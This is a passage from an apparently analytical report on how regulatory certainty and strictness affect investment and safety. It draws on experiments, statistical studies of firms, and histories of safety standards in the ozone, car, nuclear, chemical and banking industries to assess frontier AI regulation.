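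That explanation is plausible, but the texts differed in more than clarity. The text for transport companies said that their regulator wanted to remove barriers and preferred voluntary guidance. That policy is more lenient as well as more specific, so certainty and stringency changed together. Also, finding a significant effect for one text but not for another doesn't prove that the two effects differ.

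Managers who read about the general law put three percentage points more of their AI budget into planning strategy, partly by spending less on training staff. Every text about regulation made managers rate safety as more important. The fall in planned AI use came mostly from firms with revenue below $10 million. Together, the extra planning and lower planned use resemble the waiting that theory predicts for the labs' customers, who are not in the race themselves.

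*Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2022) was published later and reports results from the same experiment, so it is not a separate confirmation. In a more recent survey of Danish managers, *Managing the Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2025), some managers also received information about AI regulation, but the survey measured which policies they favoured, not what their companies would do.

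### The missing experiment

An experiment on regulatory certainty would have to change what players know about a rule while keeping its average severity the same. Researchers could adapt the racing game by replacing the setback with a single fine at the end for anyone who has ever chosen Unsafe. Before any fine, always choosing Unsafe earns 62.6 points more over an average race than always choosing Safe, whether the rival always chooses Safe or always chooses Unsafe. A player who wants the highest average winnings should therefore choose Safe only if the expected fine is more than 62.6 points.

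The researchers could then draw the fine at random and vary when players learn the result. The table gives the choices that theory predicts.

| Possible fines, equally likely | Players learn the fine after the race | Players learn the fine before the race |
|---|---|---|
| 40 or 120 points | Safe | Unsafe if 40, Safe if 120 |
| 10 or 90 points | Unsafe | Unsafe if 10, Safe if 90 |

In theory, certainty makes half of the players less careful in the first row and half more careful in the second. An experiment that used only the first row could therefore make certainty look bad for safety, and one that used only the second could make it look good. Real players may also dislike uncertainty for its own sake or copy their rivals, and an experiment would measure how far this moved them from the predictions.

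Other groups could test other aspects of regulatory certainty. Researchers could reveal the fine halfway through the race, as Hurlstone and colleagues did with their threshold, or never tell players the odds. They could bind only one player in each pair, to represent a race against an unregulated rival. They should also let an accident harm both players, because players in the original game risked only their own winnings.

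The game would need further changes to test whether certainty speeds up investment. Players currently have to choose between safety and speed, so none can invest heavily in both. They should be able to buy each separately. The speed upgrade should be non-refundable and lose its value if the rule turns out to be strict, so that players have a reason to wait. Some participants should play alone. If the theory of investment is right, those playing alone will delay the purchase while the rule is uncertain, and players with a close rival will buy at once.

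Such an experiment would need roughly 140 participants in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as big as the one between the 10% and 60% risk groups. The actual number would have to be higher because paired players influence each other. Most participants could be ordinary volunteers, but including a smaller group of people who make investment or compliance decisions at technology companies would show whether experience changes the result.

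## Statistical studies of firms facing uncertain rules

Statistical studies can show how real companies invested when they did not know what their governments would do. Most find that uncertainty reduces investment. But nobody assigns uncertainty to companies at random, so researchers have to separate its effect from the effects of everything else happening at the time. Few of the companies studied were in a race like the one between frontier labs.

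### Policy uncertainty and corporate investment

Much of this research measures uncertainty by counting newspaper articles. Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016) built an index from the number of articles in ten US newspapers that mention the economy, policy and uncertainty together. They also had people read a sample, and of the articles that did discuss policy uncertainty, 68% were about which policies the government would adopt or when, and 47% were about what policies would do to the economy. The index therefore captures doubts about the content and timing of rules, but also about taxes, wars and elections.

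Uncertainty usually rises when the economy is in trouble, so a fall in investment at such times is weak evidence that uncertainty caused it. Baker and colleagues therefore compared companies that depend on the government to different degrees. Makers of guided missiles and space vehicles get 78% of their revenue from the federal government, while companies in most industries get very little. If policy uncertainty matters, companies that sell more to the government should react more strongly to the same rise in measured uncertainty.

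A study of 5,460 listed companies from 1996 to 2012 found that, for a company with half its revenue from the government, each 1% rise in an index of economic policy uncertainty added about 0.11% to the volatility that investors expected in its share price. An earlier version of the study, *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (2015), reports that policy uncertainty also reduced investment and employment in sectors such as defence, healthcare and infrastructure construction.

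This evidence is only loosely relevant to AI regulation, because a missile maker worries about losing orders rather than about new rules. In a closer parallel, shares in banks and other financial companies became more volatile when newspapers reported more uncertainty about financial regulation. That volatility shows that investors were nervous, but it doesn't establish that the companies invested less.

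In *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment*, Gulen and Ion (2016) used the index to study capital investment. They estimate that doubling policy uncertainty reduces quarterly investment rates by an average of 8.7%, according to Purdue University's *Research examines negative impact of economic policy uncertainty* (2017). The reduction grows for four or five quarters and can last for eight. Once the uncertainty ends, companies invest more to catch up, as the theory of waiting predicts.

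The effect is stronger for companies whose investments are harder to reverse and for those that depend more on government spending. That pattern is the best evidence that companies are waiting, but it isn't conclusive, because companies with hard-to-reverse investments, such as steelworks, may also suffer more in a recession, whatever the government does. Gulen and Ion estimate that policy uncertainty may account for almost a third of the 32% fall in capital investment around the 2008 financial crisis. Demand and credit were also shrinking at the time, so the true share could be quite different.

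### Medical devices and the cost of going first

In the United States, a company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell a new high-risk medical device. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Stern compared the first company to seek approval for a new kind of device with the companies that followed. The first companies spent an average of 7.2 months (34%) longer in the approval process.

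Stern's study of 30 years of FDA data found that approval times had little to do with how novel a device was. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* attributes the delay to confusion over procedure. Officials were unsure how to judge the results of different kinds of trial, and companies were unsure what data to collect. After the FDA published guidance on nine devices, approval times for later applicants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months.

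Of all the studies here, this one comes closest to separating the effect of a rule's clarity from the effect of its strictness. But the FDA may publish guidance once it has learned how to evaluate a device, and approvals might then have become faster even without the guidance. Nine devices is also a small sample.

The pioneer bears the delay while the regulator learns how to evaluate the new device, and its competitors benefit from what the regulator has learned. Stern calculates that the delay adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. The share of companies short of money is 25% to 52% smaller among pioneers than among followers. If governments required approval before a lab could release a frontier model, unclear procedures would make it less attractive to be first, and good guidance published in advance would remove that deterrent. California's SB 53 requires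 no such approval, so for now the comparison applies only to a system that a government might adopt.

The strictness of rules also affects innovation in medical devices. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers linked FDA records to patents and insurance claims and found that deregulating devices led to more and better new technologies, especially from smaller and less experienced companies. Severe adverse events did not increase. A reform that made device rules both clearer and less strict would probably speed up innovation, but nobody could tell from the result how much of the speedup came from clarity.

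### What a broken promise does to the next rule

Many US states require electricity companies to get a share of their power from renewable sources. The value of a new wind farm depends partly on whether that requirement will last. To measure investors' doubts, Fabrizio looked at whether a state had repealed an earlier law restructuring its electricity industry. Between 1996 and 2001, 24 states passed such laws, and eight later repealed them.

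Fabrizio's *Investments Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2011), an earlier presentation of the study, gives the average renewable capacity that investors added each year in states that adopted a renewable requirement:

| | Before the requirement | After the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| States with no past repeal | 28 megawatts | 204 megawatts |
| States with a past repeal | 45 megawatts | 108 megawatts |

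Investment rose by 176 megawatts a year in the first group and by 63 in the second. In Fabrizio's regressions, which also account for electricity prices, population, politics and existing renewable capacity, a renewable requirement had no significant effect on investment in states with a past repeal.

Only eight states had repealed a law, and they may have been unusual in ways that also discouraged wind farms. To check this, Fabrizio used features such as whether voters elected the utility commissioners to predict which states would repeal, and got similar results. But the presentation lists the small number of states as a limitation and leaves open whether findings from electricity apply elsewhere.

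Studies of renewable energy requirements apply poorly to a lab's decision to build a data centre. A renewable requirement creates the demand for a wind farm, so uncertainty about the requirement makes the farm's income uncertain, whereas AI safety rules don't create the demand for frontier models. The studies apply much better to spending on audits, evaluations and compliance staff, because safety rules create part of the demand for these. A lab that expects Congress or a court to override a state safety law has less reason to spend heavily on complying with it, just as investors built less where they expected the state to reverse its renewable requirement.

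Fabrizio also found that a state's past repeal did not reduce investment aimed at unmet demand in the wider region. Investors who distrusted one state's policy could still sell to its neighbours. Frontier labs sell in many countries, so doubt about one country's rules should affect their total investment less than a local firm's.

Court challenges offer another way to study uncertainty about a rule. *Waiting on the Courts* (Dorsey, 2017) uses a lawsuit against a US clean air rule that made some coal-fired power plants less likely than others to have to comply, so it can compare plants in the same industry at the same time. But even this design mixes certainty with stringency, because a plant that will probably escape a rule also expects a lighter burden. Lawsuits rarely make the outcome harder to predict without also changing the expected cost, which is what isolating certainty would require.

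### Venture investment after Europe's data protection law

Opponents of AI regulation often cite the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared funding for new technology companies in Europe and the United States before and after the law took effect in May 2018. This method, called difference-in-differences, uses the change in the United States to estimate what would have happened in Europe without the law.

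MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding* reports a study's finding that the number of European deals fell by 17.6% relative to the United States and the amount per deal by 39.6%. Together, those declines would halve total funding, but the same article says total funding fell by $3.38 million from an average of $23.18 million, or about 15%. Because these figures conflict, the finding that funding fell is more reliable than any estimate of how much.

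The comparison may also exaggerate the damage. Suppose Europe and the United States each have 100 deals, and investors respond to the law by moving ten from Europe to the United States. Europe now has 90 and the United States 110, a gap of 20, although no deals have been lost overall. A follow-up study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), suggests that something like this could have happened, as it found that US investors shifted towards ventures closer to home. According to ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, the number of European deals led by US investors fell by 21% relative to deals in the United States, and the money invested fell by 13%.

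The law's timing allows a partial test of how certainty affects investment. The EU enacted the law in April 2016, so investors knew its text and deadline two years before it applied. If doubt about the text had been holding them back, they should have invested more once it was final. If they feared the burden of complying, they had reason to withdraw at once, since a new company usually needs more than two years to succeed.

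The version later published in a journal, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, found much smaller effects in those two years than after the law applied. Investors may have paid little attention until companies had to comply, or they may have been concerned mainly about enforcement, which remained unpredictable after the text was settled. Fines could reach 4% of a company's global revenue, as INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* notes, and nobody had yet seen how regulators would use them. The investment data can't separate the effect of a heavier burden from that of doubt about fines, so the GDPR is poor evidence for or against the value of regulatory certainty.

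### Share prices during Italy's ChatGPT ban

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT after finding that it violated data protection law. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) used the ban to estimate how much the technology was worth to the companies that used it. Shares in the Italian companies most exposed to generative AI underperformed those of less exposed companies by about 9%. Olin Business School's *A cautionary tale* (2023) gives a figure of 8.7% for a comparison with similar European stocks during the month-long ban.

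These losses look too large for the direct effect of one month without a chatbot. A company worth 20 times its annual profit would lose only about 0.4% of its value if it lost a month's profit. Either investors feared that the ban would last or spread, or something else happened to these companies in April 2023. The first explanation would mean that uncertainty about the ban's future mattered more than the ban itself, but the share prices aren't enough to confirm it.

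The published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, more narrowly compares Italian financial analysts with foreign analysts who covered the same companies. During the ban, the Italian analysts used less AI and issued fewer earnings forecasts than the foreign analysts. Because both groups covered the same companies, events at a particular company can't explain the difference. This is good evidence that a sudden ban affects the people who use AI, but it doesn't show how a lab invests when it can't predict the rules.

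### How investors reacted to AI laws

*Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty* (Shen, 2025) is an event study, which compares share prices just after a piece of news with what the overall market's movement would predict. Shen measured companies' exposure to AI by how much their managers and analysts discussed AI in conference calls. In the ten days after President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, the most exposed companies underperformed the least exposed by 1.84 percentage points. The gap shrank when Shen left out the largest companies. The elections of Trump in 2016 and Biden in 2020 produced no significant difference, which suggests that investors were reacting to AI policy rather than politics in general.

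Shen attributes the 2023 losses to regulatory uncertainty. But the order also promised stricter oversight and gave investors more information about what the government wanted. The prospect of stricter oversight could have caused the losses even if uncertainty had fallen.

Shen also reports that shares in large companies with high AI exposure returned between 0.67 and 0.99 percentage points a month more than standard models of risk can explain. Shen interprets this as the extra return investors demand for bearing regulatory risk, which would make raising money more expensive for these companies. A simpler possibility is that AI did better than investors expected. Shen's attempts to measure expected returns directly gave mixed results, though the prices of options on the largest US companies fit the regulatory explanation.

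Investors welcomed other laws. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, studies the European Commission's first proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. Companies with both a large European business and fast AI hiring earned higher returns on the news, especially if they had experience of complying with other rules. Their investors may have expected the law to burden competitors more, as in Salop and Scheffman's theory of raising rivals' costs. According to a summary by Gies College of Business (2025), shareholders also responded well to US state and local laws against the misuse of AI, and the companies affected became less risky.

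*Return Dynamics of Reporting Regulation*, a study of European company reporting rules from 2000 to 2022, comes closer to isolating the effect of certainty. On average, the rules had no consistent effect on companies' value. But share prices rose in the quarter after a decision resolved uncertainty, and rose more where uncertainty had been greater, though the gains then faded.

Investors apparently like certainty, at least briefly, but companies don't necessarily invest more when they get it. In the earlier example of a firm racing a rival, announcing the rule early raised the firm's expected profit but made it less likely to invest.

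No published event study appears to have examined California's veto of SB 1047 in September 2024 or the delay to the EU's AI Act. The veto's effect would be hard to measure. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares at the time, and the share prices of listed companies would have moved only to the extent that the veto surprised investors. If the bill would have cut a company's value by 0.5% and investors already thought a veto 80% likely, the news would have raised its share price by about 0.1%, far less than a normal day's movement.

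Even a clear reaction would have been hard to interpret. Governor Newsom's veto removed a strict bill, but he also called for new language in a future bill (Fortune, 2024), so companies still had to guess what California would require. The European delay is ambiguous too, because the Commission's proposal of November 2025 postponed part of the law without narrowing its scope, as the Montreal Economic Institute points out. Companies would get more time to comply with the same duties, but in the meantime they could not be sure of the deadline.

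### AI spending while the rules kept changing

Big technology companies have invested heavily in AI while these rules were in flux. In March 2026 the economist Anton Korinek noted that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had spent more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in the previous year, more than triple what they had spent a few years earlier (ENS, 2026). If "a few" means three, their spending grew by about 44% a year.

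| Year | Event | Effect on strictness | Effect on certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Biden issues his executive order on AI | Raised it | Mixed |
| 2024 | First part of the EU's AI Act takes effect | Raised it | Clearer dates, vague duties |
| 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 | Lowered it | Left a successor bill open |
| 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order | Lowered it | Showed that orders may not last |
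| 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | Raised it slightly | Raised it |
| 2025 | European Commission proposes to delay part of the AI Act | Lowered it for a time | Put the deadline in doubt |
| 2025 | Trump orders a challenge to state AI laws | Could lower it | Put state laws in doubt |
| 2026 | US government restricts Mythos and Fable | Raised it sharply | Lowered it |

Few of these events made the rules easier to predict. In March 2026, three months after Trump's order on state laws, *Trump deadlines to discourage state AI laws come and go* (Whitford and Miller, 2026) called regulatory certainty for AI "a pipe dream". GlobalCapital's *Europe must bolster capital markets in response to US AI interventions* describes how Anthropic cut off all public access to Fable, even in the United States, after the export control directive in June. A company that had planned its revenue around that model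 could hardly have foreseen this.

If unclear rules had been making companies postpone most of their AI investment, their spending could not have tripled before the rules were clear. The growth is therefore good evidence against a large delaying effect at the frontier, but much weaker evidence against a small one, which nobody could detect from total spending alone. If policy uncertainty doubled over the period and Gulen and Ion's 8.7% estimate applied to these four companies, the extra uncertainty would have cut their spending from about $329 billion to $300 billion, and its growth from 3.3-fold to threefold.

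The growth doesn't rule out the opposite effect either, since fear of rivals may have led companies to invest sooner because the rules were unclear. American rules were also becoming less strict in some respects, which would encourage investment for a different reason, and demand for AI was rising. With only four companies and a single upward trend, almost anything else that rose between 2023 and 2026 would appear to have caused the growth.

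Shortages of chips and electricity could also hide an effect. If they limited how much companies could build, clearer rules might have raised the number of data centres companies wanted, or unclear rules lowered it, without changing the number they built. The effect might appear only once supplies caught up.

These totals also cover large technology companies as a whole, not just frontier training. Microsoft and Amazon, for example, rent computing power to many customers. If a lab postponed a training run because it feared a new restriction but kept buying chips, the spending figures would not show the delay.

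### What applies to a few well-funded labs

Reviewing the evidence in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026) found mixed results for regulation but much more consistent evidence that uncertainty discourages investment and innovation. This seems right for ordinary companies, but it doesn't follow that uncertainty slows frontier labs.

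Unclear rules may do less to slow the leading labs than to keep smaller challengers from catching up, partly because a lab with ample funding can hire lawyers, prepare for several possible rules and survive a delay. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen cite a study of 61 countries in which companies heavily exposed to European markets lost an average of 8% of their profits after the GDPR. Small technology companies lost more, while large IT service providers had no significant loss. The pioneers in Stern's study were also less likely to be short of money.

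Well-funded labs still depend on investors, whom uncertain rules could deter even if they did not deter the labs. Venture investors invested less in new European companies after the GDPR. But ENS gives OpenAI's valuation as $500 billion, so investors have been willing to pay a great deal for a frontier lab while the rules governing it were unsettled.

Competition is a more serious obstacle. An average effect of −8.7% could result from many companies waiting while a few hurried to get ahead of a rival, and theory predicts that frontier labs would be among those that hurried. A study would have to compare companies with and without close rivals, which researchers could hardly do with frontier labs alone because there are too few of them.

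The results apply better to safety spending. If a law is a lab's main reason to pay for an audit or a compliance team, the lab is much like Fabrizio's wind investors, and doubt about whether the law will last should make it spend less. Unstable safety rules could then make labs less careful without slowing the race. To measure this effect, researchers would need comparable figures for each lab's safety spending before and after a law came into doubt.

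## Histories of safety standards in other industries

Binding safety rules for frontier labs are too new to show their effects over a decade. Chemical companies, carmakers, nuclear utilities and banks have worked under such rules for much longer. Their histories record what firms expected, what they spent money on, which competitors a standard covered and whether safety improved, although each history has a single outcome and many possible causes.

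### Ozone: research that followed the threat of rules

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how DuPont, the largest producer, looked for substitutes when it expected regulation and stopped when it no longer did.

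In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to extend a ban on CFCs in aerosols to other uses, and eventually to ban the chemicals altogether. Regulation soon became less likely, because new scientific reports cut the predicted ozone loss to between 2% and 4% and the Reagan administration was unsympathetic to further rules. DuPont then stopped funding its research on substitutes. *Du Pont*, a campaigners' history of the company, attributes the halt to the lack of political pressure once Reagan took office. The company itself said that customers would not pay more for a substitute while they could still buy CFCs. These explanations are compatible, since substitutes were forecast to cost five to ten times as much as the most common CFCs, and only a rule could create much demand for them at that price.

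The threat of regulation returned after British scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. By the following year, DuPont's environmental manager thought strict US regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first. In September 1986 the company endorsed international limits on CFCs and resumed work on substitutes. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50% cut in CFC production, a year later. DuPont therefore changed course when strict regulation became likely, before anyone knew its terms.

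DuPont had good reason to want limits on CFCs to apply to its foreign rivals too. The United States had banned most aerosol uses of CFCs in 1978, but the governments of the main European producers had refused to follow. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that US manufacturers lost 20% of the world market because of the ban. DuPont's support for the Montreal Protocol depended partly on assurances from US officials that European producers would gain no advantage from it.

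In March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs entirely. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* described intense competition from companies in Japan and elsewhere to replace CFCs in a market worth $2.7 billion a year. By the end of 1989, according to ACHR News, DuPont's researchers had filed 20 patents for one family of substitutes, and the company began selling them in 1991. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) reports that the Montreal Protocol has since halted 99% of global production of ozone-depleting chemicals.

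A clear and strict rule on CFCs sped up a race to make a safer product. DuPont also expected to earn more from the substitutes than from CFCs, because few companies had the skill to make the substitutes. AI labs have no obvious equivalent, since a lab that spends three more months on testing usually ends up selling much the same model.

DuPont never had complete certainty either. It wanted to use chemicals called HCFCs as a stopgap, and argued that even the possibility of a ban would discourage investment in them. In 1990 Congress voted to eventually ban the most widely used one. Meanwhile, electronics companies lost patience and switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning, which undercut the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. They could do so because the treaty limited the harmful chemicals without prescribing replacements.

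### Cars: a fixed target with movable dates

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required a 90% cut in carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from new cars by the 1975 model year, and a similar cut in nitrogen oxides a year later. No carmaker yet knew how to achieve this. *Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) calls a standard "technology forcing" if firms cannot meet it with existing technology.

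The Clean Air Act gave carmakers exact emissions targets, but the deadlines were less firm. The Act let the EPA grant a one-year extension, which the agency refused in 1972 and then granted in 1973 after a court told it to reconsider. The EPA set weaker interim limits, which still led manufacturers to fit catalytic converters to most 1975 models. The EPA and Congress later postponed the full hydrocarbon standard until 1980 and the carbon monoxide standard until 1981. Congress also relaxed the target for nitrogen oxides.

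General Motors and Ford invested heavily in emissions research, according to a passage that Hudson quotes in *Regulator credibility*. Catalytic converters went into production in 1975, and a more advanced version that also treats nitrogen oxides followed in 1981. The passage cites Gerard and Lave's *Implementing technology-forcing policies* (2005) for the suggestion that Chrysler may have held back because it doubted that the EPA would enforce the Clean Air Act. That doubt was reasonable, because the maximum fine was $10,000 per car, far more than most new cars cost, and imposing it on every car might have closed one of the country's largest employers. In the terms of the earlier two-lab example, the fine (f) was enormous, but the probability of enforcement (p) was small.

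An extension can also punish the firms that expected the deadline to hold. A company that has already paid for the new technology must compete with one that hasn't, so both have less reason to prepare early the next time a legislature sets a deadline.

The EPA did remove one uncertainty that carmakers could not resolve themselves. Lead in petrol ruins catalytic converters, so they were of little use unless drivers could buy unleaded petrol. *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* dates the first rules requiring unleaded petrol in cars with converters to 1974, just before those cars went on sale.

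The standards covered every new car sold in the United States, including imports, so a manufacturer could not escape them by building cars abroad. Foreign competition may have helped the standards, since Honda developed an engine that met the original 1975 limits without a catalytic converter, which made it harder for American companies to call those limits impossible. The American companies had recently settled an antitrust suit over an alleged agreement to delay pollution controls.

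Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues find in *Regulating Untaxable Externalities* that new US vehicles emit over 99% less air pollution per mile than when standards began in 1967. The rules were tightened repeatedly over that half century, so the 1970 targets account for only part of the reduction. Still, the delays did not stop the technology from arriving, perhaps because officials kept changing the deadlines without giving up on large reductions.

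Technology forcing has worked less well elsewhere. Gerard and Lave compare the Clean Air Act with the airbag mandate of 1969, and argue that how officials implement such policies strongly affects whether the technology develops and spreads. Regulators repeatedly postponed the airbag requirement and withdrew a version of it in 1981. Airbags became mandatory in all new American cars only in the 1998 model year. California had to scale back its 1990 requirement for zero-emission vehicles because manufacturers could not build them at a reasonable price.

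### Nuclear power: frequent inspections and broad standards

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities could expect tougher regulation but did not yet know the details. A presidential commission called for strict federal standards and told the industry to set and police its own. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

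*Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the official US report on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, explains how INPO works. Every two years, a team of about 20 inspectors, many on loan from other utilities, spends two weeks at each nuclear site and several more weeks on analysis. INPO then grades the site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president reveals all the grades to the chief executives of the 26 utilities in a private room. An executive whose plant gets a 4 must explain the grade at that meeting.

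Insurance and federal regulation reinforce this peer pressure. The industry's mutual insurer charges lower premiums for sites with better grades, and a utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight. INPO also tells the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) about serious problems. From 1984 its inspectors reported lapses at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. When the owner failed to fix them, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then criticized the owner's recovery plan so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs.

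INPO's enforcement was more predictable than the content of its standards. It discouraged its inspectors from relying on checklists, so a utility couldn't predict every fault they would find. But the utility could be almost certain that they would come, that its peers would see its grade, and that a bad grade would have consequences.

The utilities spent $99 million on INPO in 2010, or just under $1 million for each of their 104 reactors. In Camacho's *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026), an INPO executive estimates that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. If INPO prevented one such shutdown per reactor every ten years, the savings would roughly cover its fees, though utilities also had to pay for the improvements that inspectors wanted.

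Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that American reactors ran about 60% of the time a year after the accident and more than 90% of the time by 2010. The oil spill report adds that automatic emergency shutdowns became much rarer and that the rate of radiation accidents fell to a sixth of its 1980s level. Rees regards the change as a success for self-regulation in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the first detailed history of it.

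It is uncertain how much of this INPO caused, because the NRC was inspecting the same plants. Running time is also a better measure of reliability than of the chance of another meltdown. The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) found that the NRC had left some high-priority safety issues open for nearly 20 years. But INPO did sometimes put safety ahead of output. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that INPO persuaded some companies in its first 15 years to shut plants or delay opening them until they had resolved specific problems.

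### Chemicals: a common code without penalties

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Chemical companies feared that public anger would bring stricter regulation of the whole industry. In October 1989 the main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a safety and environmental code that its members had to adopt. Its roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output, but competitors outside the association did not have to follow the code.

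The code listed more than 100 management practices and set no limits on pollution. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less office paper. Firms assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a firm for falling short.

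King and Lenox used federal data on toxic releases to compare members of Responsible Care with other chemical firms. Members were dirtier than others in the same line of business, and in one set of regressions they also improved more slowly. This gap was no longer significant in a second set, which allowed for permanent differences between firms, but that test has little power because it relies on the few firms that joined or left during the study. The safest reading is that Responsible Care did not speed up members' improvement, though total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half across the industry.

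Later studies report worse results for pollution and better results for accidents than earlier ones did. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimates that the programme raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% at members' plants relative to comparable plants. Their companion study, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), finds that it prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A different statistical method gives a reduction of only 0.66, which would be about 15% from the same starting level.

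A likely reason for the contrast is that accidents make news and steady emissions usually don't. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King measured how an accident at one chemical firm affected the share prices of other firms in the industry. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost the other firms about 0.3% of their value. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, it cost them about 1.1%, and after that the loss was negligible. The industry had repaired its reputation, but there was no sign that members were cutting pollution faster.

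The association eventually added outside checks. King's Tuck School of Business essay, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, credits these and other reforms with a positive effect. But *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, found that compulsory certification from 2005 had no significant effect on accidents. Inspection may achieve little where a bad result has no consequences for the firm, which would explain why it worked better at INPO.

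### Banking: an exact formula

A bank's capital is roughly the money from its shareholders that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Holding more capital makes a bank safer but usually less profitable, so banks in a strict country may lose business to those in a lenient one. When central banks were drafting a common standard, Lichtenstein, in *Introductory Note to the Basle Committee Paper on Proposals For International Convergence*, quoted a warning about "an inbuilt tendency towards competitive deregulation", the banking equivalent of race dynamics between AI labs.

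Few safety standards have offered as much certainty about content, timing and coverage at once as the Basel Committee's *International convergence of capital measurement and capital standards* (1988). It set the same minimum capital requirement for banks in the Group of Ten leading economies. Banks learned the formula in July 1988 and had until the end of 1992 to comply. About 100 countries eventually adopted the standard.

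The formula required banks to hold capital of at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. As the political scientist Ranjit Lall explains, government bonds had a weight of zero and ordinary corporate loans a weight of 100%, so a loan of 100 to any company required capital of 8. *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (Jackson, Furfine and colleagues, 1999) reviewed more than 130 papers for the Committee itself. The average ratio at major banks rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996, with the biggest increases in countries that started near or below 8%. The review concludes that the accord probably made weak banks hold more capital, at least at first, though pressure from investors may explain part of the rise.

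Banks then learned to exploit the formula. Suppose a bank has capital of 8 and corporate loans of 100. Half the loans are safe and would lose 1% in a bad year, and the other half are risky and would lose 10%. A bad year would cost the bank 5.5, which it could survive. If it sold the safe loans and lent the money to other risky borrowers, its official ratio would still be 8%, but a bad year would cost it 10 and wipe out its capital.

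Securitization, the sale of loans in bundles, made such changes easy. By March 1998 the ten largest American banking groups had about $200 billion of these bundles outstanding, not counting mortgages. Jackson and colleagues caution that banks also had other reasons to sell loans, but conclude that the ratios were starting to lose their meaning at some banks.

Researchers found no persuasive evidence on whether the Basel accord on bank capital had reduced competitive inequality between banks. Differences in accounting and in the cost of raising capital probably affected competition more than the accord did. The free-market Cato Institute argues that the accord made the financial system less stable. There is also some evidence that the accord may have slowed the industry's main business for a time, by leading American and Japanese banks that were short of capital to lend less during downturns.

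### Which parts of certainty mattered

The five industries had different kinds of certainty, and precise content did not reliably lead to the best results.

| Standard | Content and dates | Enforcement | Rivals bound | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Clear, then tightened | Strong, through trade limits | Nearly all producers | Production almost ended |
| Clean Air Act | Clear targets, shifting dates | In doubt at first | All cars sold in the US | Large cuts, some of them late |
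| INPO | Broad standards, regular inspections | Strong | Every US nuclear utility | More reliable plants, fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care | Vague, no deadlines | Almost none | Members only | No faster cut in pollution, perhaps fewer accidents |
| Basel accord | Exact formula and date | By national supervisors | Major international banks | More capital, then avoidance |

Safety improved most where firms expected a standard to have consequences and could not lose much business to competitors outside it. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) improved safety at US nuclear plants with broad standards, while the exact formula in the Basel bank capital rules let banks take more risk without breaking any rule. Knowing a standard's details early mattered less than one might expect. DuPont acted on CFCs before the Montreal Protocol existed, and General Motors and Ford invested in emissions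 controls although the Clean Air Act allowed for extensions.

How strict the requirements are also matters. CFC producers and carmakers could not meet the demands on them by carrying on as before, so certainty encouraged them to develop something new. Members of Responsible Care could be sure that nobody would punish them, which gave them no reason to improve.

This pattern comes from five famous cases that differ in many ways besides their rules. The DuPont and carmaker cases make it more convincing because each allows a comparison within a single industry. DuPont stopped and restarted the same research as its expectations changed, and Chrysler may have responded differently from General Motors and Ford to the same law because it expected weaker enforcement.

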